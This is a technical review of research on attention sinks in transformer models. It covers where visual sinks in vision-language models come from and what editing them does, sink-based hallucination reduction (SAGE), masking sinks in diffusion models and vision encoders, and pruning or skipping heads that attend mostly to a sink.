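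Zhang and colleagues traced the visual sinks to the direction of their keys. After subtracting the average image key, they compared each image token's key with that of the text sink, the text token that gets the most attention from the question. In full-attention models, whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt, the visual sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.95, while other image tokens had similarities near zero.

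They then edited the keys to test whether this alignment causes the attention. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text sink's direction from the aligned keys cut their share of the image attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. When they copied the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 97% of the image attention, compared with 4% when they copied a random key of the same length. These tests used only 20 images, but the effects are very large. Three other models gave similar results once the edit allowed for an offset in Pixtral's image keys.

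The full intervention applies a similar edit at every layer. It flags image tokens whose similarity to the text sink exceeds 0.5 and resets the component of their keys along the text sink's direction to the median for image tokens. If more than 2% of the image tokens in a layer qualify, it leaves that layer unchanged. It doesn't edit queries or values, so it directly changes only where attention goes. The table shows its effect on the four full-attention models with strong visual sinks.

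| Model | Text sink's share of attention | V* accuracy | Same answer as before | Most-attended image token in the target box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% | 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% | 98% | 0% → 41% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% | 94% | 0% → 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% | 97% | 0% → 16% |

The probabilities for the first word of the answer also barely changed, with a KL divergence of at most 0.004. Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual sinks take their attention from the text sink and that the model makes almost no use of what they contain. They found similar results on HR-Bench, another test with high-resolution images.

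### Why the attention goes back to the text sink

Most of the attention freed from a visual sink would go to the text sink even if the two had no special connection. Renormalisation preserves the proportions among the remaining tokens, so the one with the most attention, usually the text sink, gains the most. Suppose a head gives 0.70 of its attention to the text sink, 0.10 to a visual sink and 0.20 to ordinary image tokens. Removing the visual sink and renormalising raises the text sink's share to about 0.78 and the image tokens' share to about 0.22.

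| Edit | Text sink | Visual sink | Other image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Remove the visual sink and renormalise | 0.778 | 0 | 0.222 |
| Move the visual sink's weight to the other image tokens | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| VAR, with 60% taken from both sinks | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

Renormalisation gives the text sink 78% of the freed attention, and the other image tokens gain only 11%. Moving the same weight directly to them raises their attention by 50%. VAR more than triples it, and 0.42 of the 0.48 it moves comes from the text sink. (VAR would edit this head only on the hallucination benchmarks, because two thirds of its image attention goes to non-sink tokens.)

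Editing the visual sink's key makes it an ordinary token rather than removing it, but the softmax redistributes the attention in the same way. The rise in the text sink's share is therefore weak evidence for borrowing. The experiments on keys are much better evidence because they show that the same direction draws attention to both the text sink and these image tokens.

The claim that the model doesn't use the visual sinks rests on their small contribution to the attention output. In the four models, these sinks held 29% to 77% of the image attention at the layer where they were strongest, but the vector they contributed was only 3% to 16% as long as the full attention output. Their value vectors were short and pointed in roughly the same direction as the text sink's. A head therefore produces about the same output whether it attends to a visual sink or to the text sink.

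Zhang and colleagues also dropped image tokens in the later layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's answers stayed the same whether or not the dropped tokens included the sinks. But the answers also stayed the same when they dropped three quarters of all the image tokens, so this test could hardly have detected a role for the sinks.

### Where the edit does change the model

Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to tokens within a limited distance, so when the image is large, the question's tokens can't attend to the text sink. In those layers, the visual sinks then have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output. On V*, the key edit changed 15% of Gemma-4-12B's answers and 22% of the smallest Gemma-4's, but accuracy fell by at most three points.

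To test whether these sinks replace the text sink, Zhang and colleagues shrank the images until the whole prompt fitted within range. Between 37% and 49% of the question's attention then moved to the text before the image. The text sink received little of it, so the image tokens seem to replace the earlier text as a whole rather than one token. Shrinking the image also removes detail, which complicates the comparison. The edit had a much smaller effect on Gemma-4's output on HR-Bench, and they have not found out why.

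The edit also hurt Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak visual sinks. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on V* and by 13 or 14 points on HR-Bench. The edit created a new sink in an early layer, with nearly 1,000 times the average image attention. When the edit skipped the first quarter of the layers, V* accuracy was 65%, close to the 66% from a second run without the edit.

Removing visual sinks from the attention map can still help when the map is used outside the model. Zhang and colleagues left the model unedited and, when it became uncertain, used its attention map to crop the most-attended part of the image and show that part to the model again. Over 28 combinations of model and benchmark, crops chosen from a cleaned map, with the sinks removed, raised accuracy by 4.1 points on average, and crops from the original map raised it by 2.9. On V*, Qwen3-VL-8B cropped the wrong region 78% of the time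 with the original map and 10% of the time with the cleaned map. Most of the gain therefore comes from showing the model a crop, and cleaning the map adds about a point by making the crop more likely to contain the right region.

### Do the results conflict?

The two groups agree that removing visual sinks barely affects the answers of most models they tested. They seem to disagree about what happens when the freed attention goes to the rest of the image. Zhang and colleagues moved all the attention on visual sinks to the other image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They did this once in all heads and once only in heads that gave more than half their attention to the image. Accuracy stayed about the same both times, but the answers changed somewhat more than under the key edit.

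Unlike VAR as published, this test left the text sinks alone and edited attention only while the model read the prompt. Taking attention from all sinks in all heads left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to answer, whereas taking it only from visual sinks in all heads did no apparent harm to the newer models. The models differ, but the simplest explanation is that taking attention from the text sinks caused the failure. VAR's gains may also come from reducing attention to text sinks, in heads where this lets the model use more image information.

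The flat result also can't rule out a small gain. One V* question changes the score by half a point, and VAR's average gain on Qwen2-VL-7B's general benchmarks was only 0.7 points.

The findings conflict more directly on why VAR works. Kang and colleagues attribute the gains to more attention on the relevant parts of the image. In Zhang and colleagues' test, attention to the target object rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B without improving accuracy. Extra attention to the right place is apparently not enough to improve answers, at least when the difficulty lies in a small detail that the model may not have received clearly.

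*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) disagrees with both groups about the value of visual sinks, arguing that those passed from the image encoder to the language model "play a crucial role". But these may not be the same tokens that the two groups studied. Kang and colleagues select tokens by their massive activations in the language model, and Zhang and colleagues by the attention they receive there, whereas the paper's claim is about tokens that were already sinks in the encoder. A fair comparison would apply the same masking test to each set of tokens in one model.

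The effect of moving attention may also depend on the layer. *SAGE* (2026), which introduces the Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis method, found that attention in early and final layers falls on nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in middle layers changes with the question. Applying the same edit to every layer could therefore be unnecessary in some layers and harmful in others.

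LSG is more flexible: it trains a small gate on the visual sinks while the main model stays frozen. The gate could keep useful sinks and suppress the others. But because the gate learns from data, a gain from LSG wouldn't by itself show that visual sinks were harmful.

### Using sinks in the answer as warning signs

*SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, March 2026) has the same name as Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis but works differently. It treats sinks in the generated text as points where a model is likely to start inventing things. Its sinks are a fixed list of punctuation marks and the conjunctions "and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet", so a comma counts as a sink even if it draws little attention. SAGE intervenes whenever the model generates one of these tokens.

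1. Collect the nouns and adjectives generated since the last sink.
2. Map where in the image the sink token attends, using the middle-layer head that gives the image the most attention.
3. Map which parts of the image most affected the prediction of the collected words, using Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients.
4. Divide the area that the two maps share by the total area they cover.
5. If the result is above 0.5, strengthen the current attention pattern. Otherwise weaken it, so that attention can spread to other parts of the image.

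Shukla and Kira justify the timing with their finding that 88.4% of hallucination errors came within five tokens after a sink. But they don't report what share of all generated tokens fall within that window, and the figure means little without it. If a sink occurred regularly after every 5.7 ordinary tokens, 88% of those tokens would fall within the window, so about 88% of errors would too, even if they had nothing to do with sinks.

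A few printed answers give a rough idea of the real base rate. Shukla and Kira print four captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote without SAGE. In these, 38 of 124 words (31%) come within five steps after a listed sink, counting whole words instead of the model's smaller tokens. In a longer LLaVA-1.5-7B answer printed by Kang and colleagues, 34 of 73 words (47%) do. If these texts are typical, errors are concentrated after sinks, at two to three times the base rate. But five hand-picked texts can't establish that, and captions with more commas would have a higher base rate.

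Shukla and Kira don't specify whether they count an error from the invented object itself or from the start of the phrase that leads up to it, such as "wearing a tiny blue party hat". The choice affects how many errors in the four captions closely follow a sink. Comparing the captions with SAGE's corrected versions suggests that LLaVA-1.5 invented eight things: people, bicycles, a tram, a party hat, a garden, a person, a dog and chopsticks. Only the tram and the chopsticks come within five words after a sink, but most of the others would too if errors were counted from the start of the phrase.

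Even if invented objects do cluster soon after sinks, attention might have little to do with it. Writers and language models often introduce new objects after a comma or an "and", so invented objects should appear there too. The right comparison would be between the share of invented objects that closely follow a sink and the share of correctly named objects that follow one equally closely.

### How well SAGE reduces hallucination

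The next table shows the percentage of captions that mention an invented object, measured on MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rival is the best of six other methods on each model.

| Model | SAGE | Best rival | SAGE every ten tokens | SAGE without Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.3 | 25.7 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Shikra | 24.3 | 24.6 | 41.3 | 50.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 23.8 | 23.5 | 39.9 | 49.6 |
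| InstructBLIP | 25.7 | 32.5 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.1 | 20.1 | 34.6 | 38.3 |

SAGE beat the best competing method on three of the five models. Shukla and Kira report an average relative improvement of 10.65% across this measure and the share of mentioned objects that are invented. That average counts as gains three results where SAGE did worse, and correcting the signs lowers it to about 7.6%. The comparison leaves out the unmodified models, so it doesn't show how much SAGE improves on ordinary decoding.

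On the AMBER benchmark, SAGE produced the lowest share of invented objects on all five models. On three of them, its descriptions also included more of the real objects than those of any competing method, so the drop in errors there didn't come merely from describing less. On MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL-7B, at least one competing method included more real objects.

Grad-CAM appears to contribute a lot, but the version without it is a poor control. That version compares the area covered by the sink's attention with half the image. Focused attention would rarely cover that much, so this version may weaken attention almost every time.

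Another ablation has a similar flaw. Shukla and Kira tested strengthening and weakening attention separately, each time setting the other factor to zero. Since SAGE multiplies attention by these factors, the neutral setting would be one, and zero would remove the attention it applies to. The poor results of these versions therefore don't show that SAGE needs both strengthening and weakening.

Intervening every ten tokens did much worse than intervening at listed sinks, which is the best evidence that SAGE's timing matters. But a fixed interval often interrupts a phrase before its noun has appeared, so Grad-CAM has only part of the phrase to check. One could test whether attention sinks matter here by comparing interventions at punctuation marks that draw a lot of attention with interventions at marks that draw little.

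## Can diffusion models and vision encoders do without their sinks?

Several diffusion models keep working when experimenters mask their strongest sinks, and they degrade far less than left-to-right language models do. Vision encoders can do without sinks among the image patches, but they seem to need a sink somewhere else.

### How diffusion models differ

A diffusion model produces its output over many steps, updating all of it at each step. An image generator, for example, starts from random noise and gradually removes it. Every position can attend to every other. A left-to-right language model generates one token at a time, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to.

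Diffusion language models start from a row of mask tokens, which are placeholders for missing words. At each step, the model predicts all the missing words, fills in the highest-confidence predictions, and leaves the rest masked for the next step.

### Masking sinks in Stable Diffusion 3

Wu and Summa ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion 3, which processes the prompt's text tokens and the image tokens in the same attention blocks. At each step, they masked the one or five tokens that received the most attention in each head. For each of 553 prompts, they generated a picture with the mask and one without, using the same random seed so that both started from identical noise.

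The table uses three measures. CLIP-T is the similarity between a picture and its prompt according to the CLIP model, and it averages about 0.33 here. HPS-v2 is a score from a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, and is zero if they are identical.

| Sinks masked | CLIP-T change (95% interval) | HPS-v2 change | LPIPS from the normal picture |
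|---|---|---|---|
| Top one, layer 12 | −0.0005 (−0.0017 to +0.0007) | +0.0003 (p = 0.42) | 0.189 |
| Top one, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 (−0.0001 to +0.0020) | +0.0001 (p = 0.85) | 0.242 |
| Top five, layer 12 | +0.0011 (+0.0003 to +0.0020) | −0.0020 (p = 0.001) | 0.314 |

Wu and Summa treat any CLIP-T change below 0.002 as practically zero, and all three changes are smaller than that. The small gain for the top five sinks is unreliable, since another table in the same paper lists that change as −0.001.

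HPS-v2 falls by 0.0020, which is less than 1% of the score, but good image generators also differ very little on this measure. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three quite different generators, whose HPS-v2 scores ranged only from 0.2928 to 0.2968. The fall is half of that range.

The result for a single sink held up in further checks. On 5,000 captions from the COCO photograph collection, CLIP-T stayed the same to three decimal places. Wu and Summa also tested SDXL, an older design that handles image-to-image and image-to-text attention in separate modules. When they masked sinks in the network's middle block on 100 prompts, CLIP-T changed by +0.0004 (−0.0005 to +0.0014) for the image-to-image module and by −0.0003 (−0.0019 to +0.0012) for the image-to-text module.

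The value interventions are weaker evidence. Quality stayed about the same when Wu and Summa replaced the sink's value vector, but they used only 32 prompts and apparently edited the first token in the sequence instead of the sinks identified at each step. The first token was the top sink less than 0.2% of the time, so we learn little about the real sinks by replacing its value.

These edits are all much milder than the ones that make language models collapse. Masking the strongest sink in layer 12 multiplies the other attention weights by only 1.1. Masking the top five, which together get 31% to 42% of the attention, multiplies the rest by 1.4 to 1.7. Masking a language-model sink that gets 80% of the attention would multiply the rest by 5. Wu and Summa also edited at most three layers, while evicting a language model's first token from the cache affects every layer.

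### Does the picture get worse, or only different?

Masking sinks changed the images far more than masking random tokens did. Wu and Summa tested this on 64 prompts by masking the same tokens in every head of layer 12, which is harsher than masking each head's own top sinks.

| Tokens masked | LPIPS, sinks | LPIPS, random tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.053 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.104 | 4.2 |

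The random control masks the same number of tokens, but probably not the same type. Of 48,000 sinks that Wu and Summa recorded in Stable Diffusion 3, all but one were text tokens. Image tokens make up most of the sequence, so if the random tokens came from the whole sequence, nearly all of them were image patches. Masking only the text sinks gave an LPIPS of 0.160, against 0.037 for masking only the strongest image tokens. Part of the sixfold gap may therefore come from interfering with the prompt, and random text tokens would have been a better control.

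A large LPIPS doesn't mean the picture is worse. A new random seed also produces a completely different picture, usually of the same quality. In the examples Wu and Summa print, masking the sinks changes the layout, viewpoint or style but keeps the subject. They conclude that sinks affect which picture the model produces, but aren't necessary for matching the prompt.

Another of Wu and Summa's measurements casts some doubt on this reading. They used FID, which measures the distance between two collections of images, to compare masked pictures with normal ones. It was 432 for the mildest edit and over 990 for the other two. Changing only the seeds gave 115, and changing the sampling method gave 331. Wu and Summa call the masked figures comparable to a change of sampling method, but those figures are 1.3 to 3 times as large. New seeds change every picture and still give a much lower FID, so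 masking may shift something across the whole collection, such as colour or texture. We don't know whether that shift makes the pictures worse, because Wu and Summa didn't compare either collection with real photographs.

CLIP-T could also miss errors of detail, such as the wrong number of objects or two swapped colours. Wu and Summa took their 553 prompts from GenEval, a benchmark that checks such details with an object detector, but they did not use the detector. They did test the pictures with a separate model that answers questions about them, and found no loss (+0.0001, with an interval from −0.0039 to +0.0040). No human judges compared the pictures.

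Li and colleagues used GenEval's own scoring on FLUX.1, another diffusion model. When they removed the tokens at three common sink positions at every step, the score fell from 67.1 to 64.8, while ImageReward, a second model of human preferences, rose slightly. The fall may be partly noise, but the score also fell to 65.5 when they removed the tokens in only the first half of the steps, and to 65.0 in only the second half. Preference scores may well miss some mistakes.

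Heavier masking does lower the preference scores. Masking ten sinks in layer 12 reduced HPS-v2 by 0.005 more than masking ten random tokens, and with 50 tokens masked the difference was 0.020. CLIP-T showed no significant change even at 50, but its interval of −0.008 to +0.004 is far too wide to establish that nothing changed.

### Moving sinks in diffusion language models

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025), Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues made a broader edit, masking sinks in every head and layer of three models. They found that many sinks move while the model writes. In LLaDA-8B the sinks tend to shift right as the text fills in, and in Dream-7B they tend to shift left. In MMaDA-8B they are rarer and mostly stay put. The sinks are often mask tokens, line breaks or punctuation marks.

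Their formal definition can't be right as printed, because it requires a sink's average attention to exceed that of the other tokens by 3, and attention weights never exceed one. They probably meant three percentage points, a threshold that would include some fairly weak sinks.

At each step, Rulli and colleagues used the previous step's attention map to find the top sinks in each head, then masked them. For comparison, they did much the same to Llama-3.1-8B, a left-to-right model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

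| Model and test | No masking | 1 sink | 5 sinks | 10 sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, GSM8K | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | 76 | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| MMaDA-8B, GSM8K | 54 | 53 | 54 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 85 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 60 | 64 | 61 | 57 |
| LLaDA-8B, HumanEval | 37 | 37 | 39 | 35 |
| MMaDA-8B, HumanEval | 16 | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

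Masking one sink hurts the diffusion models far less than it hurts Llama. Rulli and colleagues say it lowers the diffusion models' performance by less than 1%, which understates Dream's three-point loss on GSM8K, but Llama loses 83 points. Masking ten sinks does substantial damage to LLaDA and MMaDA. The main results don't compare this with masking ten random tokens, so some of the damage could come from hiding ordinary content.

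A mask based on the previous step could miss a sink that moves between steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because MMaDA's sinks mostly stay in place and masking five of them did it little harm. A new sink could also form elsewhere as soon as the old one is masked, and the final scores wouldn't show this.

Like first-token sinks, these moving sinks pass on little information. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that value vectors in LLaDA had an average length of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens. In Dream, the averages were 3.15 and 7.79. They then trained diffusion language models with an extra token that attends only to itself but that every other token can attend to. The extra token raised scores on seven of eight benchmarks in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and on six of eight in one with 1.5 billion. In the smaller model, it worked about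 as well at the end of the text as at the front.

So a model with two-way attention can learn to use a fixed sink, and may work better with one. This doesn't conflict with the masking results, since a model can tolerate losing something that helps it. Pruning methods designed for left-to-right models automatically protect sink tokens. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that methods for pruning diffusion models shouldn't, because the sinks in these models move.

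### Moving a vision encoder's sinks outside the image

Vision encoders also work without a language model, for example to classify images or find objects. They have two-way attention but process each image only once. In many encoders, a few patches, usually in plain background, have extremely long hidden-state vectors and draw strong attention from the CLS token, which summarises the whole image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) removed these outliers by training encoders with extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image.

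*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes registers that require no training. The method relies on a small set of feed-forward neurons that produce the outliers.

1. Run the encoder on a set of images and find the patches with unusually long vectors.
2. Find the neurons that are most active at those patches in the layers up to where the outliers appear. Jiang and colleagues use 10 neurons for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2.
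3. Add one extra token to the input, consisting entirely of zeros.
4. On each new image, copy each chosen neuron's highest activation to the extra token, and set that neuron to zero at every other token.

The outliers and the attention they attract then move to the extra token. Making the same edit to randomly chosen neurons didn't move the outliers, even when Jiang and colleagues gave those neurons the same high activations.

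The next table shows the effect on two encoders. The first three rows come from small linear models trained on the encoder's output. The fourth uses the CLS token's attention map to separate an object from its background, and the last measures how often an algorithm locates an object without labels.

| Task | DINOv2 | DINOv2, test-time register | DINOv2, trained registers | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP, test-time register |
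|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, % | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| Labelling image regions, overlap score | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Estimating depth, error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.382 | 0.603 | 0.595 |
| Separating objects by attention map, overlap score | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Locating objects, % | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 | 30.8 | 30.9 |

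The attention maps become visibly cleaner, and tasks that depend on individual patches benefit most. DINOv2 gained more than 21 points at locating objects, nearly matching the version trained with registers, but OpenCLIP's score hardly changed. OpenCLIP improved more on the attention-map test, though the share of pixels it labelled correctly fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. Classification performance stayed the same.

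Outliers harm these tasks because a patch that becomes an outlier loses its own content. Jiang and colleagues used this effect to defend a CLIP model against images with a misleading word written on them. These images fooled the model 50.5% of the time, and moving the outliers onto the patches containing the word cut that to 7.5%.

They also added a test-time register to the image encoder of a vision-language model, without passing the register on to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. This is evidence against the claim in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that sinks passed on from the encoder play a crucial role, at least for the kinds of questions in those benchmarks.

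The encoder still needed the large activations, but it didn't need a sink inside the image. When Jiang and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero everywhere without moving their activations to the extra token, OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying images without further training dropped by about 20%. When they did move the activations there, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. As with massive activations in language models, the test doesn't separate the effect of the attention that the outliers absorb from the effect of the content they pass on.

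### What explains the contrast with language models?

The left-to-right models that collapse have causal attention and a sink in a fixed position, and they can't revise their output. Any of these properties could cause the collapse, and comparing these models with diffusion models can't separate their effects.

Li and colleagues' other main result has the same problem. Infinity-2B generates a picture in 13 stages, starting with a single token for the whole image and adding finer detail, and each stage can attend only to itself and earlier stages. The first token is among the top five sinks in every head they analysed. The table shows what happened when they removed that token from a given stage onwards.

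| First token removed from | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| Never | 64.6 |
| Stage 1 | 11.4 |
| Stage 2 | 22.8 |
| Stage 3 | 53.8 |
| Stage 4 | 62.9 |
| Stage 8 | 63.4 |

FLUX.1 kept most of its score without three of its sinks, but each of those was the strongest sink in at most 13% of heads, so most of its sinks remained. Infinity's first token also represents the entire picture at the start, so removing it early removes content, which may well be the main cause of the collapse. If the token mattered mainly as a place to put spare attention, removing it from stage 4 should still have done serious harm.

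Causal attention alone is a poor explanation for why some models need their sinks, because OpenCLIP has two-way attention and removing its outliers still damaged it. Fixed position doesn't explain much either, since MMaDA's sinks mostly stay in place and masking five did no harm, while OpenCLIP's outliers change position from image to image and removing them did. These comparisons are rough, because zeroing neurons is a different edit from masking attention, and a 20% loss of accuracy is far milder than Llama's failure.

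Repeated revision fits these cases better, because OpenCLIP makes only one pass, while the diffusion models make many and can recover in later ones. Rulli and colleagues suggest that in text, masking a sink may make the model less confident about the words that depended on it, so it leaves them for a later step. They also think two-way attention helps by giving information other routes.

If later steps repair the damage, the damage should be greater when a model takes fewer steps. Wu and Summa varied the number of steps in Stable Diffusion 3 and found no clear drop in CLIP-T at 50, 20 or 8 steps. But the edit did so little harm at any setting that there was little to repair. A better test would be to mask sinks in a diffusion language model, where masking ten does measurable damage, while varying the number of steps. None of these studies did that.

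Differences in training could matter more than any of the three. Xiao and colleagues' small models all used causal attention and could not revise their output, yet some collapsed far more severely than others without their first tokens. A clean comparison would train models on the same data with causal or two-way attention, then remove an equal share of attention from the sinks in every layer. It would also need to measure the error after a single step, before the model can correct it.

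## Can heads that attend mostly to a sink be switched off?

Many heads that attend mostly to a sink can be switched off with little effect on multiple-choice scores, but switching them off can badly damage a model's ability to write out a solution. Some heads with high sink scores also matter a great deal on particular tasks.

### Dormant on one text, active on another

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, called a head dormant when it attends mainly to a first token whose value vector is close to zero. They zeroed the output of each of three heads in Llama-2-7B and measured the change in the model's loss. According to Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, the result could depend on the kind of text. One head was dormant on Wikipedia articles, where zeroing it left the loss unchanged,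 but active on code from GitHub. Testing that head only on Wikipedia would have suggested that the model didn't need it.

### Which measure finds inactive heads?

A head's output can also be very small when the head doesn't attend to the first token, for example if it spreads its attention over several tokens with small value vectors. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore compared six ways to find inactive heads.

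| Score | A head may be inactive if the score is |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | high |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | low |
| Average length of all value vectors | low |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | low |
| Average length of the head's output | low |

They also divided each score by its average over the heads in the same layer, which made 12 scores in all. For each question, they zeroed every head whose score passed a threshold, so the set of zeroed heads varied by question. They looked for the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the unmodified model's. The table gives averages over 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families.

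| Test | Heads zeroed, using attention to the first token | Heads zeroed, using the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 10.0% | 21.4% |

The best single score was the average length of a head's output relative to its layer. It found the most inactive heads on MMLU in eight of the 14 models.

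The table's comparison favours the last column because it uses the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen after the results were known. This choice doesn't explain the whole advantage. On the three models with separate figures for relative output length, that score alone found 8.6% of heads, against 2.6% for attention to the first token. The four OLMo-2 models, one base model and three fine-tuned versions of it, account for 58% of the gap on MMLU. Without them, the averages are 10.3% and 5.9%.

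"Inactive" is also too strong a word for some of these heads, which still produce some output. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-Instruct on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to include heads whose output was up to 46% of the layer average.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads with the most attention to the first token were mostly not the ones with the lowest output. When each score was set to flag about a tenth of the heads, fewer than 19% of those flagged by the value and output scores were also flagged for first-token attention, compared with about 10% expected by chance. This is less overlap than the idea that idle heads dump their attention on the sink would suggest. However, nearly all heads in Llama-3 models have strong sinks, so the top tenth includes only a small part of them.

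As it stands, the method can't speed up a model, because it computes a head's output before deciding whether to discard it. It also covers only a single pass through the model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that when a model generates text, wrongly zeroing one head could ruin everything that follows.

### Pruning by sink score

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads permanently and tested generated text. They first removed one head at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing a head with a high sink score barely changed accuracy, while removing one with a low score sometimes lowered it.

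They then ranked the heads by their average attention to BOS on MMLU questions and removed the highest-scoring ones together, leaving the first and last layers unpruned. To remove a head, they zeroed the part of the output matrix that carries its output into the residual stream. The table shows scores before and after pruning at a ratio of 12.5%. All scores are out of 100 except perplexity, where lower is better.

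| Test | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.7 → 59.4 | 65.3 → 63.4 | 70.1 → 69.0 |
| Average of eight multiple-choice tests | 64.8 → 64.1 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 64.9 → 64.3 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 60.5 → 58.8 | 70.4 → 63.4 | 44.2 → 37.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.8 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 75.0 → 54.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 39.2 → 26.3 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 86.1 → 31.7 |
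| GovReport (summaries) | 27.0 → 14.0 | 30.2 → 23.7 | 30.0 → 23.5 |
| WikiText perplexity | 10.2 → 11.3 | 7.7 → 11.2 | 17.3 → 19.9 |

Qwen3-4B lost about one point on MMLU but 54 points on GSM8K. Gemma-3-4B's multiple-choice average hardly changed, but its summarization score fell by almost half. Testing only on MMLU, as Yu and colleagues did when searching for heads to calibrate, would miss losses like these.

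One reason may be that errors accumulate over longer answers. If pruning adds a 1% chance at each token of a mistake that makes the answer wrong, a 100-token solution has a 37% chance of avoiding one, compared with 99% for a one-token answer. Another possible reason is that Sok and colleagues chose the heads on MMLU, and a head that is inactive on exam questions may be active during arithmetic. Ranking the heads again on GSM8K questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

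Pruning by sink score still beat two established methods, which prune by the size of the weights or by the size of the weights and activations together. All four models tested scored at least 12 points higher on GSM8K with the sink score than with either method, and the larger Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its GSM8K accuracy. But removing random heads from the same layers would be a better control. High sink scores are concentrated in later layers, which are often easier to remove anyway, so the score could work partly because it selects heads in those layers.

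Tests on whole layers give mixed evidence on whether sink scores are a good guide to what can be removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a quarter of the model removed, average accuracy was 42.6% when the later layers were removed first and 39.0% when layers were chosen by sink score. In the other three models, choosing by sink score did better than removing layers in order from either end.

### Skipping heads in long contexts

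Sink scores can also be used to skip attention temporarily. *SinkRouter* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) skips attention that is expected to be idle, so the model doesn't have to load its whole cache for every new token. The method works on groups of heads that share the same keys and values.

1. Process the prompt as usual, and store the length of the first token's key for each group.
2. For each new token, measure the cosine similarity between each head's query and the first token's key, and average it over the group.
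3. If the average exceeds a threshold, set the output of the whole group to zero without loading the rest of the cache.
4. Otherwise, compute attention as usual.

Liu and colleagues justify the zero with a simple bound. Suppose the first token gets at least 1 − δ of a head's attention and its value vector is no longer than ε. If the longest other value vector has length V, then

length of the head's output ≤ ε + δV

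They aim to identify heads that give the first token more than 0.65 of their attention. At that threshold δ can be as high as 0.35, so the bound alone allows a fairly large output. They argue that no other single token gets much weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, when the first token had about 0.6 of the attention, every other token had less than 0.04. But the other tokens together still get about 0.4, and their contributions can add up if their value vectors point in similar directions.

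Averaging over a group also risks skipping a head that matters. If three heads have similarities of 0.9 and the fourth has 0.1, the average is 0.7. A threshold of 0.55 would skip all four, even if the fourth were retrieving something important.

Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that the method skips about 60% of the groups. The next table gives some of the results.

| Test | Full attention | SinkRouter |
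|---|---|---|
| LongBench average, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| LongBench average, Llama-3.1-70B | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| LongBench average, Yi-9B-200K | 39.3 | 37.9 |
| Passage retrieval in LongBench, Yi-9B-200K | 59.5 | 50.5 |
| InfiniteBench average, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Questions in a conversation about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.5 | 37.0 |

The method largely preserved average scores and roughly doubled generation speed with a context of 512,000 tokens. For Yi-9B-200K, nearly all the small loss in the LongBench average came from passage retrieval, where the model must find one passage among many.

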